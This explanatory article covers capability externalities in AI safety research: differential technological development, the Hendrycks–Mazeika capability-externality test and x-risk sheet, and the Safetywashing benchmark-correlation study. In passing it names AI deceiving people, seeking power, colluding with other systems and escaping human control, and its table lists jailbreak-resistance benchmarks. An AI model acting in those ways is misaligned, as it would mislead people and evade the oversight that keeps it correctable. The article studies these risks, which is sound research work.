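# Capability externalities as a criterion for choosing AI safety research problems

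## What is a capability externality, and why would a safety agenda avoid one?

A capability externality is an increase in the general capabilities of AI systems caused as a side effect by research meant to make them safer. Some researchers consider this side effect harmful and choose their problems to limit it. Others doubt that it does harm, and a few consider it a benefit. The disagreement is about safety research agendas, which are sets of problems that a group proposes to work on, with a reason for thinking that solutions would make AI less dangerous. One agenda might aim to detect when a model is lying, and another to keep a model's behaviour steady on inputs unlike anything in its training data.

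General capabilities are abilities that help a system across most tasks, such as reasoning, planning, prediction and following instructions. Telling moth species apart, by contrast, is a narrow skill. In a large language model, most general ability comes from pretraining, the long and expensive first stage in which the model learns to predict the next word across a very large amount of text. In a shorter second stage, called fine-tuning, developers train the model on chosen examples or ratings to shape how it behaves. Researchers measure the results and compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule.

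Much safety work happens in fine-tuning, and a change that makes a model better behaved can also make it more useful. People on every side of this dispute cite the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly.

In economics, an externality is an effect on people who had no part in a decision and whose gain or loss is not reflected in the price. It can be harmful, like factory smoke, or beneficial, like the protection a vaccinated person gives the neighbours. Applied to AI capabilities, the term usually implies harm. The company that sells a language model, and most of its customers, see better reasoning simply as an improvement. Only someone who already thinks that more capable AI brings a disaster closer would see it as a harm.

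Developers use the term "alignment tax" for the performance, money or time they give up to make a system safer. The tax is negative if the safer method also performs better, and companies will adopt such a method without persuasion. So one researcher can call a result a capability externality while another calls it a negative alignment tax, and they will disagree about whether it is good.

### Differential progress, from 2002 onwards

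The idea behind the criterion is older than any worry about the side effects of safety research. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) argued that nobody can probably prevent the development of a technology with large commercial potential, and that a single breach of a ban on something like a self-replicating nanobot could be fatal. But people can influence how fast different technologies develop and perhaps the order in which they arrive. He therefore recommended what he named differential technological development, which meant slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less hazardous. For example, defences against hostile nanomachines should be in place before many independent powers can build the machines, and vaccine research should stay ahead of biological weapons. According to *Differential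 progress*, the EA Forum's wiki entry on the wider concept, Bostrom meant this as an alternative to slowing technology as a whole.

Bostrom considered a development that advances offence and defence equally to be neutral for security, unless responsible countries had it and could use it to widen their lead over potential enemies. Readers who know the present debate may be surprised that he also listed superintelligence among the technologies worth having early. He reasoned that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that it could help with the other dangers.

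One reason to focus on the order in which technologies arrive is that people may be unable to prevent them permanently. Anders Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* builds on what Bostrom later called the technology completion conjecture: unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. Sandberg reviewed a long list of attempted bans, from margarine to blinding lasers, and found none that was completely effective. Bans can hold when a technology needs large and visible infrastructure, or when hardly anyone wants it. People tend to get around them when they can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight and have strong reasons to want it. If every important capability eventually arrives, only the order is left to choose, and it can matter a great deal.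 Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and thinks that the reverse order would have spared the New World its massive pandemics.

Sandberg credits the concept to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, although the 2002 paper had already defined it. The book did develop a complication that the paper had barely touched, which Bostrom called technology coupling, where advancing one technology predictably brings another. His main case is whole brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain in enough detail to run it as software. Someone who expects a copied human mind to be safer than an AI built from scratch might want to fund the scanning. But long before the copies worked well, the same knowledge would probably lead to neuromorphic AI, which borrows mechanisms from the brain without reproducing anyone's mind or values. According to *Superintelligence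 27*, a reading group's summary of the relevant pages, the case for promoting emulation is stronger for people who worry less about neuromorphic AI and who are pessimistic that humans will solve the problem of controlling a superintelligence. A capability externality is this kind of coupling on the scale of a single research project, where work intended to produce a safety method also produces a capability.

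To apply to single projects, though, the idea had to cover knowledge as well as technologies. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon extended it in 2012, in a paper that the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive Sum Project* identifies as the source of the term "differential intellectual progress". They thought that a good outcome depended on technologies and also on solving certain problems in decision theory and the theory of value before anyone built the first advanced AI. LessWrong's *Differential intellectual progress* gives their definition as "prioritizing risk-reducing intellectual progress over risk-increasing intellectual progress". Bostrom's version, which covers only technologies, is a special case of theirs. For AI, they proposed that work on the philosophical, scientific and technical problems of safety should outpace work on capability, so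 that the first superhuman AIs would be safe.

Ten years later Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, carried the principle into the academic literature on responsible innovation. Their model was climate policy, where governments have favoured low-emission technologies over the ones that they replace. Sandbrink and colleagues sort technologies into four classes:

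- Risk-increasing technologies do harm, either insidiously or through their potential to cause a catastrophe.
- Safety technologies reduce that harm by modifying the risky technology. Sandberg, who is one of the co-authors, gives the example of permissive action links, the locks that from the 1960s began to reduce the risk of someone misusing a nuclear weapon.
- Defensive technologies reduce the risk and leave the risky technology as it is.
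- Substitute technologies deliver similar benefits with less risk, as solar power does for coal.

The boundaries between these classes are not sharp. Sandberg classes seat belts and airbags as defensive, although adding airbags surely modifies the car. The scheme still helps show where capability externalities arise. Much technical AI safety research counts as safety technology because it changes the AI system itself, and changing how a system learns or decides may well improve it at other things too. Hardening a hospital's network against AI-run attacks, by contrast, is defensive work that leaves the attacking model unchanged.

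The claims for the approach became more modest over time. The first version of *Differential technology development* (2022) proposed a "responsible innovation principle". The December 2023 revision called the approach "one lens" for generating options, which policymakers would then weigh more broadly. The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink 2024), renamed it. All the versions require that somebody be able to anticipate what a technology will do and change the timing of its arrival. The co-authors considered both "sometimes viable".

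AI looks like an awkward case for that condition. Sandberg expects the approach to work less well for general-purpose technologies, because their effects are unpredictable and usually mixed, and general capabilities are general-purpose almost by definition. He still regards AI alignment as a very clear application, since disaster seems likely if powerful AI arrives before anyone knows how to make it safe. These views are compatible, because it may be obvious that safety should come first but hard to tell which research would make that happen.

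### The argument in premises

Put as an argument for choosing research problems, the reasoning runs like this:

1. More general capability brings dangerous AI nearer. *(Disputed.)*
2. Making such AI safe takes time, or at least a lead of safety over capability. *(Disputed.)*
3. Some safety research also raises general capabilities, and raises them sooner than they would otherwise have risen. *(The first half has wide acceptance; the second is disputed.)*
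4. So, other things equal, a safety researcher should prefer the work that does not.

The Alignment Forum's *Differential intellectual progress* supports the first premise by arguing that a friendly AI requires both artificial general intelligence and a theory of how to make it friendly, while an unfriendly one might need only the first. Progress towards general intelligence therefore does more to bring about unfriendly AI than friendly AI, unless somebody also does the work on friendliness.

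Bostrom gave an early version of the opposing view in 2002, when he wanted superintelligence early because it could shorten the dangerous gap between the first nanoreplicators and the defences against them. Sandberg describes a more general argument that moving to a world with advanced AI is risky, but so is remaining in the present vulnerable state, and the risk of remaining accumulates for as long as people wait. That favours a cautious but speedy approach, though he reports that the AI safety community has not settled whether the argument is correct. *Superintelligence 27* also gives a moral reason for haste, which is that most people now alive will die within a century and advanced technology might save them. How much this counts depends on how one weighs them against future generations.

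Greater capability can also remove some dangers while adding others. The textbook chapter *Safety and General Capabilities*, from the AI Safety Book, notes that a more capable language model is better at avoiding harmful or unhelpful answers, but the same improvement in reasoning may also make it better at deceiving people. The first premise will seem roughly backwards to someone who cares mainly about everyday mistakes, and much more plausible to someone worried about systems that escape human control.

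The second premise contains two claims, and conflating them has caused a good deal of later confusion. One is that safety needs *time*, measured in years before dangerous systems exist, so any acceleration is a loss, however much safety comes with it. The other is that safety needs a *lead* over capabilities, so only their relative pace matters, and a project that raises capability a little and safety a lot is welcome. Critics dispute both claims. They argue that extra years help only if someone can use them, and that some protective work has to wait for the thing it protects against. Holding progress back may also create an overhang, unused potential that allows a faster jump later.

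On the third premise, few people deny the overlap. Training a system to look further ahead may stop it from taking irreversible steps, but it will also lead the system to make longer plans of every other kind. The dispute is over the work's counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Sandberg's discussion of the "unilateralist's curse" considers many independent agents, each of whom can bring about a result alone and may misjudge whether it is a good idea. The chance that at least one goes ahead approaches certainty as the number of agents grows. A safety team that declines to develop a useful training method may therefore delay it only by the months another group takes to find it. Whether those months matter depends on the second premise.

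The qualifier "other things equal" limits how far the conclusion applies. If the first three premises hold and two projects are equally good for safety, the conclusion is close to trivial, but researchers seldom face such a choice. In 2022 Dan Hendrycks and co-authors turned the conclusion into a check for individual pieces of research, and any such check needs some way of weighing safety gains against capability gains.

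### Two invented projects

Suppose a coding assistant sometimes deletes files it should have kept. Team A builds a monitor that recognises risky commands and blocks them. Team B trains the assistant to think through the consequences of each command before running it. Both methods reduce accidents by the same amount, raising the assistant's safety score by, say, 10 points. The monitor also makes the assistant slightly more useful, raising its capability score by 2 points. Team B's training raises that score by 15 points because it improves the assistant's planning on every task.

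Projects A and B tie on safety alone. To compare them, let *w* be the harm from one point of capability, measured in points of safety. A project's net value is its safety gain minus *w* times its capability gain, which is 10 − 2*w* for A and 10 − 15*w* for B.

| Weight on capability (*w*) | Project A | Project B | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 (capability is a benefit) | 10.4 | 13 | B is better |
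| 0 (capability is irrelevant) | 10 | 10 | Tie |
| 0.5 | 9 | 2.5 | A is better; B still beats doing nothing |
| 1 | 8 | −5 | A is better; B is worse than doing nothing |

The argument in premises clearly favours A over B for any positive weight *w*. If A is not available, B is worth doing as long as *w* is below two thirds, but no benchmark gives the value of *w*.

The choice of formula can set the weight *w* without anyone noticing. Suppose the assistant began with 50 points of safety and 100 of capability. An evaluator who uses the ratio of safety to capability will approve B, because the ratio rises from 0.50 to about 0.52. An evaluator who subtracts capability from safety will reject it, because the difference falls from −50 to −55. The first has in effect set *w* at 0.5 and the second at 1. The second would approve B if the capability scale had half as many points.

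If Team B's training prevents twice as many accidents, for a safety gain of 20, then B beats A whenever *w* is below about 0.77. A researcher who moderately dislikes capability gains should therefore pick B, despite its larger spillover. To decide whether *w* is above or below that threshold, the researcher needs a view on two disputed questions: how much closer each point of capability brings the danger, and how soon someone else would have produced that capability.

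## How does the capability-externality test work?

Safety researchers used to answer such questions by intuition, if at all. *Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research*, a forum post written when OpenAI's language model GPT-2 had started a debate about what to publish, describes some consensus that people doing mainstream safety work need not worry much about advancing capabilities. The best argument for this was that someone else would probably make the same advance, likely within six months. The post's author mostly agreed but called for practical guidelines on when to worry, because nobody had evaluated the argument thoroughly and researchers who want to continue their projects have a motive to believe it.

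*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) offers guidelines of this kind for machine learning researchers in general. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, one that could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. Much of the paper explains ideas from safety engineering in other high-risk industries. The capability-externality test comes at the end of the main text, and the appendix includes a questionnaire for applying it.

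The paper supplements *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a series of forum posts that Hendrycks wrote with Thomas Woodside in the same year. Minimising capability externalities is one of the three "pillars" of their approach. The other two are copying the working habits of machine learning, such as small problems with measurable results, and considering organisations and incentives as well as the AI system itself.

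### Models A, B and C

Hendrycks and Mazeika draw a diagram that places each model on two scales, one for general capabilities and one for a safety metric, which is a score that stands in for some safety goal. A researcher starts with model A and wants to improve its safety score. Model B scores higher than A on safety and the same on capabilities, while model C scores higher on both. If the researcher reports only the safety metric, B and C will look like the same achievement.

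They consider B the clearer improvement. Greater intelligence can remove some dangers and add others, so C's overall effect on safety is uncertain, and its gain in capability counts as an externality. They object only to counting a mixed effect as safety progress. They do not regard capability as bad in itself, and they expect humanity to need a great deal of it eventually.

In this test, "general capabilities" means performance on "typical" tasks only, because no system could be generally capable across all possible tasks. According to the no free lunch theorem, no learning algorithm does better than any other when averaged over every task that one could define.

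The diagram is useful only if safety can vary independently of intelligence. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that it can, using the philosophical distinction between intellectual and moral virtues. A knowledgeable, quick-witted and rigorous agent may still be dishonest or unkind. This is clearly true of people, but that only suggests it could also be true of machines.

Some advances improve both safety and capabilities. For example, developers created pretraining mainly to make models more accurate and adaptable, but it also improved several measures of robustness and monitoring. A better form of pretraining would have the same effects whether a safety team or a capabilities team invented it, so the team's motive is irrelevant to the test.

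### Improving the balance, or adding no capability at all

The proposal contains two standards, which can lead to different conclusions about the same method. The basic standard is that research should improve the balance between safety and general capabilities, or the safety-capabilities ratio. A method may then raise capabilities as long as it improves safety more. For researchers who want to be more cautious, Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend avoiding capability externalities altogether, with safety improvements that are roughly orthogonal to general capabilities, like the step from model A to model B.

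Of the two invented projects for the coding assistant, the planning training clearly fails the strict standard, and whether it passes the basic one depends on which formula the evaluator chooses. The monitor adds 2 points of capability but would probably pass both standards, because "roughly orthogonal" allows some capability gain, though nobody has said how much.

The *Pragmatic AI Safety* posts lean towards the strict standard because Hendrycks and Woodside wanted the wider machine learning community to take up safety problems, and they thought it too risky for a community of that size to advance capabilities in the name of safety. They allowed that if safety work ever became impossible without some gain in capability, there would be more reason to accept the gain. In 2022 they saw no need for this, since they could list a dozen areas where researchers could make progress without such gains.

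### Two measurements, and the case of anomaly detection

Hendrycks and Mazeika ask researchers to measure a new method's effect on the safety metric and on something that correlates with general capabilities, such as the score in Atari video games or accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The two results show whether the method resembles model B or model C.

The worked example is anomaly detection, which means identifying inputs unlike the data a model was trained on. An image classifier trained on animals and vehicles should flag an X-ray for review instead of confidently labeling it a zebra. To do this, a detector scores every input by how unusual it is.

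The usual measure of success is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly gets a higher strangeness score than a randomly chosen ordinary input. Random guessing gets 50% and a perfect detector gets 100%. The measure is convenient because it doesn't require choosing in advance the strangeness score at which the detector raises an alarm.

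Hendrycks and Mazeika plotted the accuracy of ordinary ImageNet classifiers against their AUROC for anomaly detection, and found that more accurate classifiers also tended to detect anomalies better. A team could therefore report progress on anomaly detection just by training a better classifier. As with model C, that improvement would have come anyway as classifiers got better.

But by the trend line in the *Pragmatic AI Safety* posts, even a classifier with 100% accuracy would reach an AUROC of only about 88% at anomaly detection, meaning it would still rank the ordinary input as stranger than the anomalous one in roughly one pair out of eight. The exact figure deserves little weight because it comes from extending the line beyond the data. Still, there seems to be a good deal of room for methods that improve detection beyond what the trend predicts, and the plot includes one such method.

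The trend line also offers a better standard than a ratio of safety to capability. An evaluator can compare a method's safety score with the score that an ordinary model of the same accuracy would get. This fits the stated aim that safety research should improve safety by more than would happen by default. The standard is lenient in one respect, because a method that greatly increased accuracy would still pass if it landed slightly above the line.

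Research passes the test most easily when it doesn't change the model. According to Hendrycks and Woodside, most anomaly detection research takes an already trained model and tries to extract a better anomaly score from it. This leaves the model's classification accuracy the same.

### The x-risk sheet

Many effects will not show up on a benchmark, so Hendrycks and Mazeika also designed an "x-risk sheet", a set of 15 questions that researchers can answer about their own papers. Questions 9 to 14 cover the safety-capabilities balance. Question 8 is also relevant, though it belongs to an earlier part about long-term impact. Questions 9 and 10 require a written answer, and the rest have a box to tick for yes.

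| Question | What the researcher considers | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Competitive pressures | Does the approach trade off strongly against intelligence, other general capabilities or economic value? | To flag methods that developers under competition would drop unless regulation required them |
| 9. Overview | How does the work improve safety more than general capabilities? | To make researchers state their case, most simply by showing a safety gain without appreciable externalities |
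| 10. Red teaming | How could the work hasten general capabilities or existential risks? | To make researchers look for drawbacks in their own work |
| 11. General tasks | Does it advance tasks that capabilities researchers usually work on? | To flag overlap with ordinary capabilities research |
| 12. General goals | Does it help with prediction, efficiency, executing clear instructions, helpfulness, reasoning, planning or similar goals? | To flag work that would make a model better at almost everything |
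| 13. Correlation with general aptitude | In people, does general cognitive ability or education strongly predict this skill? | To flag skills that may come together with general intelligence |
| 14. Safety via capabilities | Does safety improve along with, or because of, other advances in AI? | To flag safety gains that depend on capability gains |

A tick counts as evidence against the work, but no single answer is decisive. There is also no total score and no pass mark.

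A method can get a tick on question 8 for making the model less capable, and on questions 11 to 14 for making it more capable. Counting lost capability against a method makes sense if the aim is for developers to use it, since few will accept a large loss of performance for safety. The ideal project under the sheet leaves capability roughly unchanged.

Question 12 lists executing clear instructions, helpfulness and informativeness alongside items like planning and recursive self-improvement. Anyone who trains a chatbot to be more helpful therefore has to tick the box, however good their safety reasons are.

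Question 13 relies on an analogy with people. If clever or well-educated people tend to be good at something, then teaching it to a model may make the model more intelligent overall. But abilities that are correlated in people may not be correlated in models, so this is probably the weakest evidence on the sheet.

Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in sheets for five existing papers, two of which they had co-written. One of the other three was a 2018 paper by Aleksander Madry and colleagues on adversarial training, a defence against attackers who make tiny changes to an image to make a classifier mislabel it. During training, an adversary searches for the most damaging small change to each image, and the model learns to classify the altered image correctly.

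The method makes models less accurate on normal images and considerably more expensive to train. It therefore improves the safety-capabilities balance, but it gets a tick for question 8. Hendrycks and Mazeika say that most image classifiers in real use don't use it because of these drawbacks. Under question 10, they mention that other researchers had found adversarial training improved the overall performance of language models. They did not count this against the 2018 paper because it was not part of that work and looked like a one-off gain.

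The sheet for Jiminy Cricket, one of Hendrycks and Mazeika's own projects, is a less clear case. Jiminy Cricket is a set of 25 text-based adventure games in which every action is labelled for its morality, so that researchers can measure how well an AI agent behaves. To run their experiments in a reasonable time, the team modified Hugging Face Transformers, a software library for language models, to generate text from GPT-2 more efficiently. Hendrycks and Mazeika admit on the sheet that this contributes to general capabilities research. Question 12 lists efficiency, but they left it unticked because the change was a minor part of the project and other tools already gave similar speedups.

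That is a reasonable defence, and the speedup was surely harmless. But the defence relies on the old argument that someone else would have done the work anyway, which the test was supposed to replace with something firmer. The sheet doesn't specify how small or how replaceable a contribution must be before the researcher can ignore it.

The people who fill in the sheet also have an interest in the result. A commenter on *a note about differential technological development*, a forum post about trading capability for safety, warns that weighing the two can lead to any conclusion, and that researchers will want to find that their own work is good on balance. Question 10 may help a little because it requires them to write down at least one drawback.

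### Truthfulness and task preferences

Sometimes a safety goal contains a capability goal, and researchers can remove it by defining the goal more narrowly. Hendrycks and Mazeika do this with truthfulness, which they split into three parts:

- Accuracy means having correct beliefs about the world.
- Calibration means having the right amount of confidence, so that the model is correct in about 70% of the cases where it claims to be 70% sure.
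- Honesty means asserting only what the model itself holds to be true.

A model that believes Sydney is the capital of Australia, and says so, is honest but inaccurate. If it adds that it is 60% sure, and it is right about 60% of the time when it says that, it is also well calibrated. Making it more accurate would make it more capable in general, because a system that reliably finds the truth would be useful for almost any kind of research. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty instead.

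The choice of metric can undo this separation. The Brier score, a common measure for probability forecasts, is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose one model always reports 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time, and another always reports 90% and is right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0.24 and the second 0.09 (lower is better), entirely because the second is more accurate. Hendrycks and Woodside recommend measures such as the expected calibration error, which averages the gap between reported confidence and actual success rate and would be zero for both models.

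Honesty research can also have some capability externalities. Hendrycks and Woodside note that a good lie detector might reveal knowledge that a model does not normally show, which developers could use to get more advanced behaviour from it. They suggest studying how the model represents truth in general, without querying what it knows.

Hendrycks and Mazeika's most contentious verdict was about learning from human preferences. By 2022, researchers were applying RLHF to language models for many tasks, such as summarising texts, answering questions and writing code. They often described this as teaching models human values. Hendrycks and Mazeika thought it mostly taught "task preferences", meaning opinions about which output does a job better. Companies had long collected such feedback to improve search engines, advertising and machine translation.

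People generally prefer the output of a smarter model. For example, people comparing two summaries tend to choose the one that shows a better understanding of the text, so training a model to win such comparisons can amount to making it more intelligent. For this reason, the *Pragmatic AI Safety* posts concluded that modelling task preferences often fails the capability-externality test. The posts added that such preferences can be inconsistent or ill-considered, and may be a poor guide if very capable AI makes the world unfamiliar.

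Hendrycks and Mazeika reached this verdict by argument, without applying their two measurements to a model trained on preferences. The argument is plausible, but it cannot show how large the capability gain was or whether the safety gain was larger. The balance standard requires that comparison, though the strict standard does not.

As an alternative, Hendrycks and Woodside proposed teaching models about more lasting values. These include intrinsic goods, such as pleasure, knowledge and friendship, and the factors that moral theories treat as relevant, such as impartiality. A description of what makes a life go well contains much less information about how to write good code. Consequentialist theories, which judge actions by their outcomes, complicate this approach because predicting outcomes is a general capability. They advise researchers to use whatever predictive ability a model already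 has and not to build a better predictor for the purpose.

### The list of open problems

The test would be useless for choosing problems if very little research could pass it, so Hendrycks and Woodside published a list of twelve areas where they thought researchers could avoid capability externalities. They rated how important and neglected each area was and how tractable it seemed, and included the main criticisms of it. They also estimated how much general progress in AI would help with each problem, and how much progress on the problem would help general capabilities.

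It is useful to ask both whether solving a problem would advance general capabilities and whether ordinary progress in AI will solve it anyway. If it will, research on the problem could pass the test by adding nothing to general capabilities and still accomplish little.

Research on power-averseness, which aims to build models that avoid gaining more power than they need, does well in both directions. Hendrycks and Woodside expected general progress to make this aim harder to achieve, because seeking power becomes a better strategy as an agent becomes more able to succeed at it. Progress on power-averseness would slightly reduce general capabilities by restricting what the model can do. The difficulty is getting anyone to use power-averse models. In their own list of criticisms, Hendrycks and Woodside ask what military would want one without international coordination.

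Cooperative AI, which aims to help AI systems work with people and with each other, needs more care. Training agents to do better in games where everyone can gain may simply make them better at games. Hendrycks and Woodside suggest instead giving agents a disposition to cooperate, such as a tendency to help strangers and return favours. They also worry about another side effect, which they call a collusion externality, where methods that help AI systems cooperate might help them conspire.

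The most doubtful entry is AI that improves the judgement of political leaders, for example by forecasting events during an international crisis. They considered it tentative and said that people should discourage the work if it started to feed into general capabilities. It is hard to see how the work could avoid this in the long run, because they envision its advanced form as a superhuman forecaster of geopolitical events, and general prediction is the first item in question 12.

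The evidence for these judgements varies a lot. Researchers had studied adversarial robustness in image models extensively, and nearly all the methods had failed to improve ordinary accuracy. For most other areas, Hendrycks and Woodside gave a few sentences of reasoning. Their judgements are sensible first guesses, and they said that researchers might have to curtail an area if its externalities became unacceptable.

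### What the test leaves undefined

Hendrycks and Mazeika did not define a ratio for the test, and even evaluators who agree to use one can disagree about where its scales should start. Suppose a new method raises a detector's AUROC from 80% to 82% and the classifier's accuracy from 70% to 72.5%. Dividing AUROC by accuracy gives 1.14 before and 1.13 after, so the method fails. But random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, so an evaluator could reasonably count only the points above 50. The ratio then rises from 0.43 to 0.44, and the method passes.

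Comparing a method with the trend line avoids this problem, but it requires safety and capability scores for many ordinary models, which may not exist yet for a new safety goal. Researchers also have to decide which capability to measure. Hendrycks and Mazeika ask whether a method *can be used* to increase general capabilities, which is a much broader question than whether it raised the score on ImageNet.

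The test also sets no time horizon. Researchers take their measurements when they finish a project, but others may find new uses for the work years later. *differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*, another forum post, gives the example of telling a language model to "think step by step". This looked like only a way to get deeper reflection out of an existing model, but it generalised widely and motivated new training techniques. A benchmark at the time could have recorded the better answers but not the training techniques that followed.

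The entry on transparency, the effort to understand what happens inside AI models, has a related weakness. Hendrycks and Woodside judged that transparency had no impact on capabilities research because, as of 2022, its insights had not helped anyone improve a model. If transparency research started to succeed, developers might well use it to build better models, and it would then no longer pass the test.

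The balance standard has a deeper problem if safety needs time and not only a lead over capabilities. In the toy model of *a note about differential technological development*, making an artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe takes 1,000 person-years of research. Many people can share 900 of these, but the other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years from start to finish. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. The balance standard could approve a project that greatly helps the shared research but brings AGI two years closer, leaving only 24 years, which is too short to finish the long pieces.

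The numbers are invented, and the conclusion holds only if some of the work cannot be sped up. A commenter on *a note about differential technological development* doubted that the arrival date matters most, and cared more about the time between people understanding roughly how to build AGI and the arrival of strong superintelligence. Keeping the systems in use close to the limit of what is technically possible might lengthen that period. On this view, some capability gains could be helpful, and a benchmark score would not distinguish them from harmful ones.

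Finally, the two measurements miss effects that come through money and adoption. A safety method can make a product fit to sell without changing any capability score. *When Is AI Safety Research Harmful* gives the example of household robots that kill babies while they clean, which nobody could sell profitably without some safety work. Revenue from safer products can then fund more capable ones. Hendrycks and Woodside acknowledged that safety has commercial value and could hasten the risks in this way. They considered the effect very small compared with that of working directly on capabilities, but gave no estimate of either.

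## Can the overlap between safety and capability be measured?

In 2022 Hendrycks and Mazeika relied mostly on argument to decide which safety goals overlap with general capabilities. Two years later a larger team from the Center for AI Safety, the research non-profit that Hendrycks directs, tried to settle the question with data. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared the safety scores of dozens of language models with their general capabilities. On around half of the safety benchmarks, the models with high scores were largely the more capable ones.

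Safetywashing means presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. If scores on a safety benchmark rise with capability, a developer can do this without intending to deceive anyone, simply by training a bigger model and reporting its score. Ren and colleagues give the example of Google DeepMind, which reported scores on a set of question-answering items as a safety result, although their creators had included the items only as a comparison for a real test of bias.

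### How the calculation works

The calculation starts with a table that has one row per model and one column per capability benchmark. The table for the main results had 26 chat models, which developers have fine-tuned for conversation, and 12 benchmarks covering common sense, mathematics, medical exam questions, general knowledge and similar subjects. Ren and colleagues analysed 27 base models, which have had only pretraining, in a separate table. All the models were open and had between half a billion and 180 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

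Benchmarks use different scales, so the next step is to standardise each column by subtracting its average from each score and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. A standardised score of 1 on the medical questions then means that a model scored one standard deviation above the average for the models in the table.

Principal component analysis reduces the 12 columns to one number per model. It finds 12 weights that make the weighted sum of a model's scores vary as much as possible from model to model, with the constraint that the squares of the weights add up to 1. Ren and colleagues use this weighted sum, called the first principal component, as the capabilities score. If there were only two benchmarks and they tended to rise together, both weights would be about 0.71, and a model one standard deviation above average on both would score 1.41. When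 all the benchmarks rise together, the result is close to a plain average. Among the chat models, the capabilities score ran from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen-1.5 to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. Zero is the average of this group, so the scores mean little outside it.

The capabilities score reduces each model's twelve results to one number, so it loses some information. It captured 70.8% of the variance in the chat models' results and 78.3% in the base models'. The remaining variance includes differences such as a model being unusually good at mathematics for its general level.

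Ren and colleagues then ran the same models on each safety benchmark, reversed the scores where necessary so that higher always means safer, and computed the Spearman correlation with the capabilities score. They call this the capabilities correlation. Spearman's method ignores the sizes of the scores and compares only the order in which they put the models. It gives 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Here is the calculation for five invented models:

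| Model | Capabilities score | Safety score | Capability rank | Safety rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | −4 | 52 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Q | −1 | 61 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| R | 0 | 58 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| S | 2 | 70 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| T | 3 | 66 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

For *n* models without ties, the correlation is 1 − 6*D* / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *D* is the sum of the last column. Here *D* is 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, or 80% as Ren and colleagues write it.

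They also correlated each safety benchmark with the amount of computation used to train the models, and mostly got similar figures. This is unsurprising, since the base models' capabilities score had a 96.5% correlation with training computation.

### What counts as a high correlation

For comparison, scores on the math sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance tests that measure much the same thing, correlate at 81.5%. The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 40% as low but set no exact threshold for "high".

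The 67.5% figure is a slightly lenient threshold for calling a safety benchmark a capability benchmark. It comes from comparing single benchmarks with each other, whereas the capabilities correlation compares a benchmark with a score combining twelve. Combining benchmarks averages out their individual quirks, so correlations with the combined score tend to be higher. According to the study's appendix, the chat models' capability benchmarks correlate with this score at 61.5% (competition mathematics) to 89.7% (medical questions), averaging about 83%. Inclusion in the score slightly raises each benchmark's correlation, so an ordinary capability benchmark outside it would probably have a correlation near 80%.

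The 40% line makes some statistical sense because, with 26 independent models, two unrelated rankings would have a correlation between about −39% and 39% in 95% of cases. But with that many models, a measured correlation of 30% is compatible with a true value from about −10% to 60%. The real uncertainty is larger because the models are not independent, since eight of the 26 are different sizes of Qwen-1.5.

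### Results by area

All figures in the table are percentages. The two calibration rows show the correlation with accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rather than with the capabilities score.

| Area | Benchmark, and what a high score means | Chat models | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | MT-Bench: a language model rates the answers in 80 conversations highly | 78.7 | 64.2 |
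| | Chatbot Arena: users prefer the answer to an anonymous rival's | 62.1 | – |
| Ethics | ETHICS: recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2 | 70.3 |
| | MACHIAVELLI: seeks little power in text-based games | −46.1 | −54.3 |
| Sycophancy | Does not repeat the user's preferred answer back to them | −66.8 | −65.6 |
| Bias | BBQ Ambiguous: avoids stereotypes when the text gives no answer | −37.3 | 30.8 |
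| | BBQ Disambiguated: finds the answer when the text gives one | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| | CrowS-Pairs: shows no preference for stereotyped sentences | 28.5 | −31.6 |
| | Discrim-Eval: treats groups alike in decisions such as scholarships | 33.2 | 14.1 |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA (multiple choice): avoids common misconceptions | 81.2 | 69.7 |
| Scalable oversight | GPQA: answers graduate-level science questions | 77.7 | 80.4 |
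| | QuALITY: answers questions about long texts | 88.8 | 90.5 |
| Calibration | RMS calibration error: confidence matches success rate | 20.1 | 2.5 |
| | Brier score: probability forecasts are close to the outcomes | 95.5 | 98.6 |
| Adversarial robustness | ANLI: handles text problems selected to fool older models | 81.5 | 74.5 |
| | Human jailbreaks: resists prompts people wrote to bypass refusals | −31.4 | −79.2 |
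| | GCG: resists text strings that an automated attack finds | −28.4 | −61.5 |
| Dangerous knowledge | WMDP: does badly on questions about biological weapons | −87.5 | −92.5 |

The human-preference rows give figures for the 2022 argument that people prefer the output of smarter models. MT-Bench looks much like an ordinary capability benchmark, and Chatbot Arena looks like one of the less typical ones. These figures do not measure how much training on preferences raises capability.

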